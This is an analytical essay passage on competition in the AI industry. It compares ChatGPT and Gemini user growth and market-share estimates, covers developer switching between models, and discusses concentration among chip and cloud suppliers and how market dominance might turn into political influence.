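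Users have not switched between AI companies as often as the lead in model quality has changed, so quality alone does not decide which one they use. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored above OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI was back in front by April 2026. Yet both companies kept gaining users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from more than 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

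The totals are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but as a weekly user in only about one week in four. The growth rates are easier to compare, and both are around 50 percent. Each company gained hundreds of millions of users, but neither gained much relative to the other.

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share range even more widely:

- Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini.
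- Loupia (2026), in *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites*, reported that ChatGPT sent 95 percent of the visitors who reached websites from AI assistants in August. Gemini sent fewer than 3 percent.
- EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers visits to the websites and apps of six chatbots in September.

These figures measure different things. For example, referrals to websites depend on both how many people use an assistant and how many links it puts in its answers.

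Graphite's figures also show how a company can lose share while it grows. Sessions on the six chatbots rose 37 percent in a year, to 76 billion in a month. A chatbot that lost a fifth of its share over that year would still have had about 10 percent more sessions.

Distribution probably explains much of Gemini's reach. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its phones, browser and search engine, and the OECD lists such default positions and bundles among the main risks to competition. But Gemini's users appear to use it less often than ChatGPT's users use ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September, which would be about 30 per user even if it had 2 billion monthly users. If Gemini had accounted for every remaining session on the six chatbots, its billion users would have averaged about 15. Graphite may miss some use of Gemini inside Google's other products, which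 would narrow the difference.

Price explains little of this, since people can use basic versions of both assistants for free. Habit seems a better explanation for why people stay with ChatGPT, since many of them started with it and have had no strong reason to leave. This explanation is closer to Adler's account of stardom than to Rosen's.

Software developers behave differently, because they can often switch models by changing a line of code. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied three model releases on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Use of each new model jumped immediately and leveled off within a few weeks. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took most of its use from older versions, not from rival companies' models. Another model became popular without any obvious loss to the others, so it seems to have enlarged the market. Many popular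 apps used several models at the same time, which makes it hard for any one AI company to take the whole market.

Quality and price matter more in this part of the market, and a developer that falls behind can lose business within weeks, then win it back with its next model. No study appears to have separated the effects of quality, distribution and price on the consumer market. To do that, researchers would need a case in which only one of these changed, such as a court order that ended a default setting.

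How concentrated the AI industry looks depends on what one counts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships between companies and finds that the market for AI models is about as concentrated as one with 28 equal suppliers. By the same formula, ChatGPT's 81 percent share of sessions would make the chatbot market about as concentrated as one with 1.5 equal suppliers. According to the study, weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

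The companies that supply AI developers may have the most secure positions. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90 percent of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. A rival chip maker needs years and a great deal of money to catch up, whereas a new AI model can overtake an old one in months.

### From market share to political power

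A dominant company can turn its position into political influence by spending its profits on lobbying and campaigns, or by threatening to withdraw a service that a government depends on. If it runs a popular assistant, it can also influence what voters read. The OECD warns that dominant companies active at several levels of the AI industry could shape regulation through "undue influence". Rules that kept out competitors would protect the profits that paid for the lobbying. One victory would therefore make the next more likely, which is an assumption behind the case for small private leads.

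The OECD describes a possibility and does not measure how often it happens. A company with a large market share may still make little profit if it spends heavily on chips to serve a billion mostly free users. Big companies also lobby against each other, so some of their lobbying spending cancels out. For example, a chip maker wants to sell to China, while an AI developer may prefer its Chinese rivals to run short of chips.

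A company's dominance can also lead the government to act against it. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone monopoly AT&T in the 1980s, although both had been among the most powerful companies in the country.

A company's threat to withdraw a service is weaker when the government has an alternative. With eight developers close to the frontier, a ministry that falls out with one supplier can switch to another, though with some difficulty. The ministry would be in a much weaker position if only one company's best model could protect its networks and the company held that model back.
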